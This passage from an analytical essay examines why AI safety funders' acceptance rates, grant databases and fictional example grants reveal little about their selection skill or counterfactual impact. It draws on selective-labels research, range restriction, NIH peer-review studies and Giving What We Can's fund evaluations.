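Comparing one year with the next is also difficult. The acceptance rate fell by about half between the two payout reports, from 37.4% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the bar had risen several times, peaked around September 2023 and then returned to roughly its early 2023 level. An LTFF manager also blamed an increase in spam for the lower rate in 2023. But the LTFF should have desk-rejected most of the obvious spam, and the share of applications it desk-rejected fell from about 25% to 19%. Excluding desk rejections, the acceptance rate fell by slightly more than half. Spam therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason, unless the LTFF had started fully evaluating irrelevant applications.

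Comparing acceptance rates between funders can be even more misleading. The Future Fund, which FTX's founder financed, made 69 grants from more than 1,700 applications to its 2022 open call. That acceptance rate of about 4% was less than a fifth of the LTFF's in 2023, yet the same LTFF manager thought the Future Fund's bar was, if anything, substantially lower than the LTFF's that year. The Future Fund accepted a much higher share of the proposals that matched its top priorities.

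The 4% figure also covers only part of the Future Fund's giving. When the fund published it, the open call accounted for about $26 million of roughly $130 million in grants and investments. Regrantors and the fund's own staff had chosen the rest.

The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 projects and funded 60, which was less than 7.5% of all applications but 59% of the shortlist.

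These figures show where most applicants dropped out, but not how good the weakest successful project was or whether a larger budget would have funded a 61st. Shortlisted applicants also revised their plans and budgets with UK AISI's staff before the final review, so some of the 60 projects might not have met the standard as first submitted.

Published success rates can influence who applies next. When the LTFF manager gave the figures for 2023, one potential applicant replied that they would have guessed a success rate ten times lower. If a published rate encourages more people to apply, the next rate may be lower even if the funder's standards stay the same.

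### Funders that look for their own grantees

An acceptance rate makes little sense for a funder that finds most of its grantees itself. Open Philanthropy said on an older page that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for accepting them and might not reply. Even if it had counted these proposals, the number would have shown almost nothing about how it chose most of its grants.

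Coefficient Giving has since moved further towards finding its own grantees in AI governance. It closed its open call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. According to its hiring post that May, staff identify a missing project, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, then look for a strong founder and help that person start it.

Suppose that staff consider twelve possible founders for the scorecard, approach three and fund the one who agrees. The acceptance rate could be one in twelve, one in three or 100%, depending on whether it counts people considered, people approached or written proposals. The other eleven people may have been less suitable, or just busy. None of these rates shows how good the idea for the scorecard had to be, because staff judged that before they considered any founders, and they may have discarded many other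 ideas first.

Much of a funder's giving can happen outside an open call even while the call is running. Coefficient Giving advised previous grantees to contact their grant investigator instead of filling in the form for the governance call. It also wanted other funders to handle projects needing less than $200,000 a year, though they could still apply if those funders had rejected them. An acceptance rate for the call would leave out many renewals and include some small projects that other funders had already rejected.

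Coefficient Giving's 99.5% figure for conditionally approved grants doesn't show its overall acceptance rate either, because it leaves out every project that failed at an earlier stage. Coefficient Giving expected to recommend about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, far more than any of the funders that publish acceptance rates.

### Why a project may be missing from the list

An organisation's absence from a funder's database can be weak evidence that the funder turned it down. Suppose, for example, that 200 AI safety projects could have applied to a fund but only 50 did. The fund rejected 22 and made grants to 20, but left two of those grants off its public list. Three other applicants withdrew, the fund referred one elsewhere, and four are still waiting for an answer. The public list shows 18 projects, so 182 are missing, and the fund rejected only 22 of those, or 12%.

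The proportion would be higher for projects known to have applied, but funders rarely publish the names of applicants. Withdrawal can be a good sign. The LTFF counted withdrawn applications in its rough 2023 figures, and the manager who published them expected that many applicants had withdrawn because they found money elsewhere. Anyone who treated these withdrawals as rejections could mistake some of the strongest projects for weak ones.

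A project can also meet a funder's standard and still get no money, at least for a while. In mid-2023 the LTFF was so short of money that it put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants above its bar. In the comments on the report by Bergal and colleagues, one applicant wrote that they had applied at the end of April and received no answer to two emails over the following four months. In the database, such an applicant would have looked the same as someone the LTFF had rejected or someone who had never applied.

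Funders sometimes change their plans after people have applied. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting that its Forecasting Fund was winding down. Staff would still evaluate the proposals they had received, but expected to fund fewer than originally announced. A rejected project might have received a grant from the same staff a few months earlier.

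Similar doubts arise when a listed organisation seems to have received too little. In the comments on the May 2026 hiring post, one reader named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why they still had funding gaps. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded nearly all of them. A member of staff replied that even an organisation doing well could have a gap. It might want money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for staff to consider a renewal. Or it might already have been approved for a large grant that outsiders hadn't heard about.

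Only one of the reasons in the reply concerned the bar for funding. It was that the organisation might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to compete with other grants. Coefficient Giving could decline to fund an expansion for that reason and still think highly of the organisation's existing work.

Even a confirmed rejection applies to one proposal at one time. One commenter argued in 2021 that if the LTFF refused to pay someone's requested wage, it must think that person would do more good by earning the money elsewhere and donating it. abergal replied that many rejected applicants could return with proposals she would be more excited to fund. The databases also can't show whether rejected projects would have done well.

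### The LTFF's fictional grants

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grants based on real applications, which let it describe projects near its bar for funding without exposing real applicants. It did this mainly to show donors what additional money would buy. An extra dollar usually goes to a marginal grant, one close to the bar, though people often assume that a donation pays for a charity's average work, or even its best.

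LTFF managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score exceeded the bar. To create the examples, Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the ranking different budgets would reach. He and Linchuan Zhang then picked applications at random from each band, and Zhang altered and combined them.

| Money raised over six months | Example of an additional grant | Corresponding bar |
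|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $120,000 for a researcher with a PhD in machine learning to develop a new approach to interpretability | Above 2.9 |
| $5 million | $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish | 2.5 |
| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research area after an earlier grant had produced no substantial results | 2.0 |
| $10 million | $2,000 to present a paper at a conference, although the managers didn't think the research especially valuable | Lower than ever before |

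The examples show how the fund's bar moves with its income, which no list of grants could show. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post appeared. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the LTFF's earlier grants in 2022 would have fallen below the bar it adopted at the end of that year, but the database does not distinguish those grants from the rest.

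The fictional grants are also a better guide to the LTFF's funding bar than the detailed write-ups in its payout reports. Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were probably not representative of the average grant and certainly not of the marginal one.

But the examples give only a rough idea of where the bar was. They leave out much of what the managers knew about each applicant, which often mattered as much as the project. The scores were precise only near the bar, because managers had little reason to distinguish a good project from an excellent one if both would get money. The $100,000 tier, meant for the best projects, is therefore less reliable than the tiers around $5 million. Blending is also a problem, because if Zhang combined a strong applicant with a weak idea from a different application, the LTFF might not have scored the result near the bar.

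One commenter suggested giving larger grants a higher chance of selection, because donors care about what each dollar achieves. Under the LTFF's method, a $2,000 travel grant was as likely to appear as a $120,000 stipend in the same band, although the stipend cost sixty times as much.

The examples also don't show how many applications fell just below the bar and how many fell far below it. A bar of 2.9 could have excluded ten good projects or two hundred. The scores are specific to the LTFF, so readers can't use them to compare its bar with another funder's.

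The second set, from November 2023, contained only narrow rejections, each based on one to three real applications. The LTFF chose the most promising projects it had recently turned down, so the examples were better than its average rejected application. Parikh said that grants just above the bar looked much the same. Within a few months, more donations allowed the LTFF to lower its bar, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the same examples as projects it would narrowly accept.

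A third set, published by December 2024, mixed narrow acceptances with narrow rejections, but the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) didn't label which were which. One reader complained about this and wondered whether all of them were rejections. The nine projects ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on making language models easier to interpret to $175,000 for three years of PhD research on predicting AI behaviour. Without labels, readers couldn't tell which projects resembled ones the LTFF had funded and which resembled ones it had rejected.

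## Can a funder's skill be judged from the projects it funded?

Suppose a funder receives 100 applications and makes 20 equal-sized grants, and ten of the funded projects succeed. Even if 50% is a good success rate for early-stage research, it doesn't show that the funder chose well. That depends on how the 80 rejected projects would have done with the money, which nobody observed.

A funder's skill at selection is the gap between how its funded projects do and how the projects it rejected would have done with the same money. Here are three funders that all had ten successes from 20 grants:

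| | Rejected projects that would have succeeded | Skill | Successes expected if a lottery had picked the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 points | 10 |
| Great skill | 8 of 80 (10%) | +40 points | 3.6 |
| Worse than chance | 56 of 80 (70%) | −20 points | 13.2 |

Two funders can differ in skill even if their lists of grants and their success rates look the same. Suppose skill is measured as the success rate of the projects a funder chose minus the success rate of those it rejected, and half of the funded projects succeeded. If an outsider knows nothing about the rejected projects, their success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the funder's skill could be anything from −50 to +50 percentage points.

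A funder can get good results without being good at selection. If half of its applicants would succeed, a funder that chose among them at random could expect about half of its grants to succeed. Some funders also improve the projects they choose from, as UK AISI did when its staff helped shortlisted applicants revise their plans. Donors have reason to value a strong pool of applicants and good advice, but neither shows that the funder can tell a good project from a bad one.

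### Seeing outcomes only for the projects that got money

Researchers who study judges, doctors and lenders have the same difficulty. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named it in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where "label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome. Their main example is bail. Researchers can see whether a defendant released before trial commits a crime or misses a court date, but they can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

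Matching jailed defendants with released ones of the same age, charge and criminal record can't reliably show how the jailed ones would have behaved, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the data, such as how a defendant acted in court. Matching grant applicants has the same weakness. An outsider could pair a rejected applicant with a funded one who has a similar degree and research topic, but the funder may also have read their references and interviewed them both. The comparison is valid only if this extra information made no difference, and it could be the main source of the funder's skill.

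Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The judges must see similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases more or less at random. Researchers start with the people whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. An algorithm then "jails" the riskiest of them until the share still free matches a stricter judge's release rate, and the researchers compare its results with that judge's.

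In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City and used differences between judges to check their results. In their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime (including failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The average behaviour of released defendants would not, on its own, have shown how much the judges could improve.

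The same idea could measure a grantmaker's skill. Suppose a fund splits 200 applications at random between two managers, 100 each, and each manager decides alone. The strict manager funds 20 projects, and 10 succeed. The lenient manager funds 40, and 16 succeed. If the two managers rank projects in the same order, the lenient manager's top 20 should also include about 10 successes, which leaves six among the other 20. So about 30% of the projects that the strict manager would narrowly reject succeed, compared with 50% of those the strict manager funds. The comparison doesn't cover the 60 lowest-ranked projects in each group, because neither manager would fund them.

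AI safety funders seldom work like this. The LTFF averaged its managers' scores, so no manager had a separate acceptance rate. Comparing funders doesn't help much either, because they see different applicants. The SFF comes closer, since several Recommenders estimate the value of funding organisations in the same round. An organisation that one Recommender rates poorly may still get money because others like it, and its results then show something about the first Recommender's judgement. But these organisations are probably better than most that the first Recommender would have turned down, because someone else thought they deserved funding.

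Other remedies need only one funder. A funder whose bar has moved can compare the projects that passed only the lower bar with those that would also have passed the higher one. For example, someone with the LTFF's scores could check whether the 28% of its earlier 2022 grants that fell below its later bar of 2.5 turned out worse than the other 72%. If they did just as well, the difference between a 2.2 and a 3 wasn't much use for predicting how a project would turn out. The test would show little about applications that scored far below the old bar of 2.0.

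A funder could also give money to a random sample of the applications it would otherwise reject. If it funded 20 of them and two succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of all its rejections would run from about 1% to 32%. If ten succeeded, the interval would be about 27% to 73%. These intervals are precise enough to distinguish the funder with great skill from the one with none. At the LTFF's average grant size in 2022 and early 2023, 20 extra grants would have cost about $740,000, or 6% of what it paid out over those sixteen months. The funder would be spending this money on projects it expected to be worse, which is a lot to ask of its donors. The expected loss would be smaller if it chose at random only among applications close to the bar, but this would test its skill only on those applications.

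### Why good scores can look nearly useless

An analyst with access to a funder's scores could test its skill using only the projects it funded, by checking whether those it scored highest did better than those that barely got money. This is a reasonable test, but it makes funders look less skilled than they are. Funded projects all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes. Statisticians call this range restriction.

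Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Suppose scores and outcomes have a correlation, *r*, of 0.50 across all applicants, and the funder accepts the top-scoring fifth. The first step in finding the correlation among funded projects is to scale scores and outcomes so that each has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 across all applicants. Each project's outcome is then *r* times its score, plus a remainder for luck and everything else the score doesn't capture. This remainder has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 − *r*².

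Choosing the top fifth narrows the spread of scores to a fraction *k* of what it was. It doesn't change the slope *r* or the size of the remainder. The variance of the outcomes among funded projects is therefore *r*²*k*² + 1 − *r*², and the correlation is the slope times the spread of scores, divided by the spread of outcomes:

*r* among funded projects = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

If scores follow a bell curve, *k* is about 0.47 for a funder that accepts the top fifth of its applicants. With *r* = 0.50, the formula gives 0.234/0.897, so the correlation falls to about 0.26. It would be about 0.33 if the funder accepted half of its applicants and 0.21 if it accepted one in twenty. A more selective funder therefore tends to look worse on this test, even if its scores are equally good.

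This funder has a lot of skill, even though a correlation of 0.26 looks weak. Its funded projects do 0.70 standard deviations better than the average applicant's project would have, and its rejected projects would have done about 0.17 worse than average, a gap of about 0.87 standard deviations.

The formula assumes that the funder chose by score alone, that outcomes rise linearly with scores, and that scores are equally accurate at every level. The last assumption is doubtful for the LTFF, whose scores were precise only near the funding cutoff. Those scores may have been a good guide to which projects to fund but a poor guide to which funded projects were better. The assumption also fails if a few projects produce most of the value, because outcomes then vary much more among the highest-scoring projects.

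Someone who knows *k* can run the formula backwards and recover the 0.50 from the 0.26, but this magnifies any error. With 40 funded projects, a measured correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.53. After the correction, the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.80, so the scores could predict outcomes extremely well or even have a slight negative correlation with them. Errors in judging outcomes would lower the measured correlation further. If two experts' ratings of the same funded projects had a correlation of only 0.5, an analyst relying on one expert would expect a correlation of about 0.18 between score and outcome, rather than 0.26.

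### When a strength looks like a weakness

Funders usually weigh several traits when choosing projects. This can make two good traits look negatively correlated among funded projects even if they are unrelated among applicants. The effect is called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946.

Imagine a funder that backs any project with a strong team or a strong idea, and rejects those with neither:

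| Type of project | Applicants | Would succeed with funding | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team, strong idea | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Weak team, strong idea | 25 | 14 | Yes |
| Strong team, weak idea | 25 | 8 | Yes |
| Weak team, weak idea | 25 | 2 | No |

Suppose half of the strong teams that apply have a strong idea, as do half of the weak teams, and the funder rejects only the weak teams without one. Among funded projects, half of the strong teams have a strong idea, but all of the weak teams do. Anyone who looked only at the grants would conclude that strong teams tend to have worse ideas.

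The outcomes are misleading too. A strong team makes success more likely whether the idea is strong or weak, and across all applicants, strong teams would succeed 46% of the time and weak ones 32%. Among funded projects, however, those with strong teams succeed 46% of the time (23 of 50) and those with weak teams 56% (14 of 25), so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the funder is too impressed by CVs. The funder's choices are very good, as its funded projects succeed 49% of the time and the ones it rejected would have succeeded only 8% of the time.

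The distortion can be large when funders add up ratings. If two traits are unrelated among applicants and a funder takes the top fifth by their sum, their correlation among funded projects is about −0.64 (again assuming bell curves). Even a correlation of +0.50 among applicants would become about −0.21 among funded projects.

If a funder's grantees from famous universities did worse than its other grantees, that doesn't show that the funder should give less weight to university prestige, because the others may have needed better ideas to get funded.

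### The dispute over medical research grants

Researchers have had an unusually good chance to test a funder's scores at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Panels of scientists score the applications, and publications and citations roughly measure what the funded projects produced.

In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They found that projects with better peer-review scores were more successful, even after adjusting for the applicant's publication history, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

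Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants that panels had ranked in the top 20% of applications, because by then the NIH often funded only about 10%. They found that scores within this group were poor at separating more productive projects from less productive ones.

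These findings are compatible because, with 130,000 grants, researchers can detect a relationship that is much too weak to be a reliable basis for comparing any two projects.

Range restriction is a partial defence of the panels. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs the panels, had already made this argument in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015). They pointed out that the funded applications covered only a narrow range of scores. The few funded despite worse scores weren't typical of applications with those scores, because NIH staff had chosen them for other reasons. Staff also negotiated changes to projects before funding them, so the scientists carried out a different plan from the one the panel had scored. They concluded that comparing funded grants' scores with their citations was not a valid test of the panels.

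A weak relationship among funded grants doesn't show that the panels are bad at judging the whole pool. Fang and colleagues kept the top fifth, the same cut as in the example above, where a correlation of 0.50 fell by about half. But range restriction doesn't answer the more practical complaint that the panels are poor at telling strong applications apart. If the NIH can fund only a tenth of applications, it has to choose between the best-scored tenth and the next tenth, so the relationship within the top fifth is the one that matters. Even with a correlation of 0.50 across all applicants, a random project from the best-scored tenth would beat a random one from the next tenth only about 61% of the time.

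Neither side could observe what the rejected applications would have produced. Li and Agha acknowledged this, but thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejected promising work, because better scores went with better results among the funded grants. That is reasonable evidence about the scores, but it supports their conclusion only if the pattern continues among applications that scored too poorly to be funded. A panel could rank conventional proposals well and still reject most of the unconventional ones that would have succeeded.

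AI safety funders provide much less evidence for judging their skill. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made far fewer grants and doesn't publish its score for each one. Many of its grants paid for things like career changes or events, whose results can't be measured by citations.

### What Giving What We Can saw from the inside

Private access may not solve these problems. In 2023, Giving What We Can evaluated two funds that make AI safety grants, the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, to decide whether to recommend them to donors.

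Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, says he saw some private information about every grant. For several grants, he saw almost the full case that Longview's staff had considered. For the rest, he saw what Longview had told donors, which usually left out some considerations. He also saw Longview's questionnaires for grantees, its internal guide to making grants, an annotated list of its advisers, and some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations.

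He learned a lot from these files about how Longview made decisions. For one technical grant that he checked closely, staff had consulted two independent experts, considered what would happen without the money, and made later payments depend on the first year's performance. He found no serious gaps in the reasoning, but he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the technical points. Another funder had referred this project to Longview, so if it succeeds, that funder deserves some of the credit for spotting it.

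Townsend could check results for an older grant, made outside the fund. Longview had forecast the grantee's performance on several measures, and public information showed that the grantee had met or beaten those forecasts. This is better evidence than a well-argued file, but it comes from a single grant. Forecasts were optional at Longview, and staff checked them only when they renewed a grant. If Longview is more likely to renew successful projects, the checked forecasts will make its record look better than it was.

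Townsend found only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it. One case can't show how rejected projects compare with funded ones, and even a full set of rejected applications wouldn't show what those projects would have achieved with funding. But a full set would have allowed outside experts to rate a mixture of funded and rejected applications without knowing which were which. If the experts couldn't tell the two groups apart, that would be a reason to doubt either the funder's judgement or the experts'.

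For a future evaluation, he wanted to look at more of the fund's best past grants. Those grants would show what the fund achieved when things went well, but ten ordinary rejections would be more useful for judging how well it chooses projects.

Longview also had no standard measure of a grant's value and no fixed funding bar. Its staff ranked the available options informally and funded the best. Townsend came to think this might be sensible for a funder making few grants, since keeping a scoring system up to date takes time that staff could spend finding or checking projects. But without scores, nobody can later test whether higher-rated projects did better.

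The LTFF used scores and a bar. According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to record its reasoning better and in more detail. The quality of the applicants is a reason to give to the LTFF, but it isn't evidence of skill at selection. Without better records, later evaluators can't easily tell whether a grant succeeded for the reasons the managers had in mind.

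Giving What We Can recommended both Longview's fund and the LTFF, and planned to split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It found no clear, justifiable reason to think an extra dollar would do more good at one than the other. Townsend thought Longview's process had less room for improvement than the LTFF's, but he didn't conclude that Longview's grants were more cost-effective. He had suspected that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might be more cost-effective than Longview's typical grant, but dropped that view after studying both funds.

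The equal split therefore didn't mean that Giving What We Can had found the funds equally skilled. Part of its case for each was that it knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks, and it hadn't yet evaluated some alternatives. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Its researchers weren't specialists in these risks, and Townsend noted that even experts often disagree about whether a grant in this area does good or harm.

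Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest. It had started Longview's fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants and written the fund's public reports. Both organisations were also part of the same legal entity at the time. Giving What We Can handed the fund's communications over to Longview partway through the evaluation. Townsend admitted that the public reports had left out the arguments against grants, although Longview's internal files nearly always included them. Readers of those reports would have had a worse impression of Longview's reasoning than its files justified.

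### The later evaluations

No later round has included either fund. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (Whitfield and Hoeijmakers, 2024) reported three completed evaluations, of two animal welfare programmes and a global health fund.

The responses to that round raised two problems that also apply to AI safety. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) runs both of the animal welfare programmes. It suggested that its detailed public reviews might have counted against one of them, because Giving What We Can's criticisms seemed to draw more on what ACE had published than on how well it made decisions internally. If so, a funder could get a better evaluation by publishing less.

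In the same discussion, a commenter imagined a funder choosing 16 grants from 100 that all have a true value of about 10. The funder's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3, and it picks the 16 highest. Every chosen project will have an estimate of about 13 or more, and the average will be about 14.6. An evaluator who saw only the files of funded projects would find excellent estimates, although the funder had no skill at selection and the projects were almost equally good. The research director of Founders Pledge, which runs the global health fund, agreed that uncertainty inflates estimates for funded grants in this way, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

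Giving What We Can's 2025 round covered GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, neither of which focuses on AI. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed Longview Philanthropy's fund and the LTFF among the next priorities for re-evaluation. Both funds then announced they were closing. Longview had granted just over $3.5 million through its fund since 2022, and decided its staff's time was better spent advising major donors.

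In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight candidates for evaluation in this area and found only one available and ready, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Giving What We Can aimed to have the results by December, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It plans a larger set of evaluations for early 2027, and EA Funds has agreed to include the Transformative AI Fund.

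*Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can's page on the Transformative AI Fund, says that the 2023 conclusion about the LTFF doesn't carry over to the new fund, because it has new full-time managers and a slightly different remit. The page does treat it as a good sign that the LTFF's managers gave the fund about $1 million that they could have distributed to grantees themselves. By early 2027 the fund will have been making grants for well under a year. Evaluators will be able to read its decisions, including its rejections if EA Funds shares them, but many of the projects it funded will still be under way.

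## What would have happened without the grant?

A funder can pick excellent projects and still make little difference if most of them would have gone ahead without its money. Suppose a fund pays a researcher's salary for a year and she writes an important paper. If another funder would have paid the same salary, she might have written the paper anyway. The effect of the grant is the difference between what she did with it and what she would have done without it.

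### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

Statisticians write this as a subtraction. Every project has two potential outcomes, one with the grant and one without:

effect = *Y*(grant) − *Y*(no grant)

Holland set out this definition in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) and traced it to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). The researcher either gets the money or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for her. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

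He described two ways around it, both of which depend on untestable assumptions. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment before. A funder could similarly use a laboratory's output last year to estimate what it would have produced this year without the grant. That might work for an established group with steady output, but not for a new organisation, which has no earlier output to use.

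The other way is to compare many projects that got money with many that didn't, and estimate the average effect. This works if the two groups were alike beforehand, as they would be if the funder had chosen at random. But a funder tries to choose the better projects, and the groups will differ more if it is good at this.

Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without the grant" doesn't fully specify one, because it leaves open what other funders would have done and what this funder would have done with the money.

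### What a refusal can lead to

When a funder turns down a project, the project may find other funding and carry on as planned. It may also go ahead later or in a smaller form, or it may end and its people do something else.

Suppose a $100,000 grant supports a project worth 10 units on whatever scale the funder uses to measure good. Without the grant, the project would have had a 60% chance of full funding from elsewhere and a 40% chance of ending, so its expected value would have been 6 units. The grant therefore raised the project's expected value by 4 units.

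| Chance of full replacement | Expected value without the grant | Expected effect of the grant | Amount in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 units | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 60% | 6 units | 4 units | $100,000 |
| 100% | 10 units | 0 units | $100,000 |

The recipient, date and purpose would also be the same in all three cases, so a reader of the database can't tell a grant that made a project possible from one that changed nothing about it.

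The expected effect is smaller still if the project could continue with less money. Suppose the chance of full replacement is again 60%, but there is a 25% chance that the group raises enough for a version worth 6 units and a 15% chance that the project ends. The grant adds 4 units in the second case and 10 in the third, so its expected effect is 2.5 units.

Even a delay in funding can do damage. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied research grants that the NIH had renewed but sometimes paid late. They used tax records to compare people in laboratories whose money arrived more than 30 days late with people in laboratories whose money arrived on time. In laboratories with only one of these grants, a delay of that length raised the chance that someone stopped working in the US by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The rise was twice as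 large for graduate students and postdocs. In laboratories with several of the grants, the delay had no effect on employment.

All of these laboratories got their money in the end, so a simple count would show full replacement. But one laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician had taken another job before the money came. Someone living on a single AI safety grant is in a similar position to a laboratory with one source of money, and may have to leave the field before a second funder decides.

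### The money that a grant frees

The 4 units in the example leave out what happens to the other funder's money. If this funder makes the grant, the funder that might have replaced it keeps its $100,000 and can spend it on something else. This funder also gives up whatever else it could have done with its own $100,000. The full calculation is:

net effect = (1 − *q*)*V* + *qW* − *A*

Here *V* is the value of the project and *q* is the chance of full replacement. *W* is what the other funder would achieve with the freed money, and *A* is what this funder would have achieved with its next-best grant, after allowing for replacement there too.

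Suppose *W* and *A* are both 5 units. The grant produces 4 units through the project and an expected 3 through the freed money, but the funder gives up 5 by not making its next-best grant, so the net effect is 2 units. If the other funder would have left its money in the bank, the net effect is −1, and this funder should have chosen its next-best grant. If the other funder had a use for the money worth 8 units, the net effect is 3.8.

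When a grant pays for a project that another funder would have supported, that funder can spend its money elsewhere. Leaving out this freed money can put projects in the wrong order. Suppose one project is worth 10 units and has a 60% chance of being funded by someone else, while a second is worth 6 units and has a 10% chance. Counting only the effects on the projects themselves, funding the first adds 4 units and funding the second adds 5.4. If the freed money would do 5 units of good elsewhere, the totals become 7 and 5.9, and the first project is the better choice. A funder that avoids every project someone else might support can therefore do less good than one that sometimes funds popular projects, provided the other funders spend well.

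### Funders that fund each other

It is harder to estimate whether another funder would have replaced a grant when the funders aren't independent. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and individual donors supplied about half. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF's therefore counts some dollars twice, unless the analyst subtracts Open Philanthropy's payments to the LTFF.

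Without the 40% of its money that came from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF would have raised its bar and dropped its lowest-rated grants, but it would still have funded the top-rated ones in full. Open Philanthropy's money, like every other donor's, therefore made the most difference to the marginal grants, so it would also be a mistake to attribute 40% of each grant to Open Philanthropy.

For many of those projects, it seems unlikely that Open Philanthropy would have paid directly if the LTFF hadn't existed. Up to 2023, its median AI safety grant was about $257,000, roughly ten times the LTFF's, and a funder used to grants of that size may not want to assess a $25,000 stipend. But it had a programme for people changing careers, so some of the LTFF's applicants could have applied to both.

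The funding platform Lightcone Commons makes the links between funders explicit. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, when several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if three funders giving away $10 million, $5 million and $1 million all want to support a $160,000 project, they pay $100,000, $50,000 and $10,000 respectively.

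If the smallest funder had stayed out, the other two would have divided the whole $160,000. The project would have received the same amount, so the smallest funder's $10,000 had no effect on it. Instead, the $10,000 left the other two with more money for the next projects on their lists. To estimate its effect, an outsider would need to know what those projects were, and a list of who paid for what doesn't include them.

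Refunds between funders also make it harder to tell what difference a grant made. The LTFF granted the Cambridge AI safety group $200,000, and SFF agreed to refund the LTFF $120,000 of that. If SFF would otherwise have given the $120,000 to the group directly, the LTFF's decision affected at most $80,000 of the grant.

### How much credit does an adviser deserve?

Advisers complicate the question further because they influence grants that other people pay for. In a 2024 forum exchange, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that it advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures on global catastrophic risks, and that in the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations in that area. The staff member added that these donors were independent and declined most of its recommendations.

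A critic replied that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The staff member said this was untrue, particularly for AI governance. The critic agreed that the share might be much lower there, but offered to bet that it was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole in 2024, after adjusting each grant for influence. The critic thought a grant that the donor would have made anyway shouldn't count at all.

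The staff member then gave the example of a pool of money to which the critic thought other donors were contributing about $20 million a year. The critic credited Open Philanthropy with half of this, $10 million a year, and compared that with the roughly $600 million a year that Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice. It would take about three such pools to bring the other donors' share above 5%. The critic admitted choosing half mostly because it was a natural figure, and said the right one could be higher or lower.

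Whether the critic's 95% is right can depend on how much credit Open Philanthropy gets for other donors' grants. Suppose it had moved $50 million of their money in a year. Those donors would make up 7.7% of the giving it influenced if it got full credit, which would make the critic wrong, but only 4% if it got half credit, which would make the critic right. The critic also gave it full credit for Good Ventures' $600 million, although some of those grants might have happened without its advice.

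Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without each contributor, their shares of the credit wouldn't necessarily add up to 100%. If a project worth 10 units needs both an adviser to find it and a donor to pay for it, removing either one loses all 10 units, so their effects add up to 20. If two donors would each have paid for the whole project alone, removing either one loses nothing, so their effects add up to zero.

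The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Each party gets 5 units in both cases. This is useful for adding up a field's achievements without double counting. A donor deciding whether to keep paying for advice needs the original subtraction, which shows what would be lost if the adviser stopped.

### Following the applicants who lost

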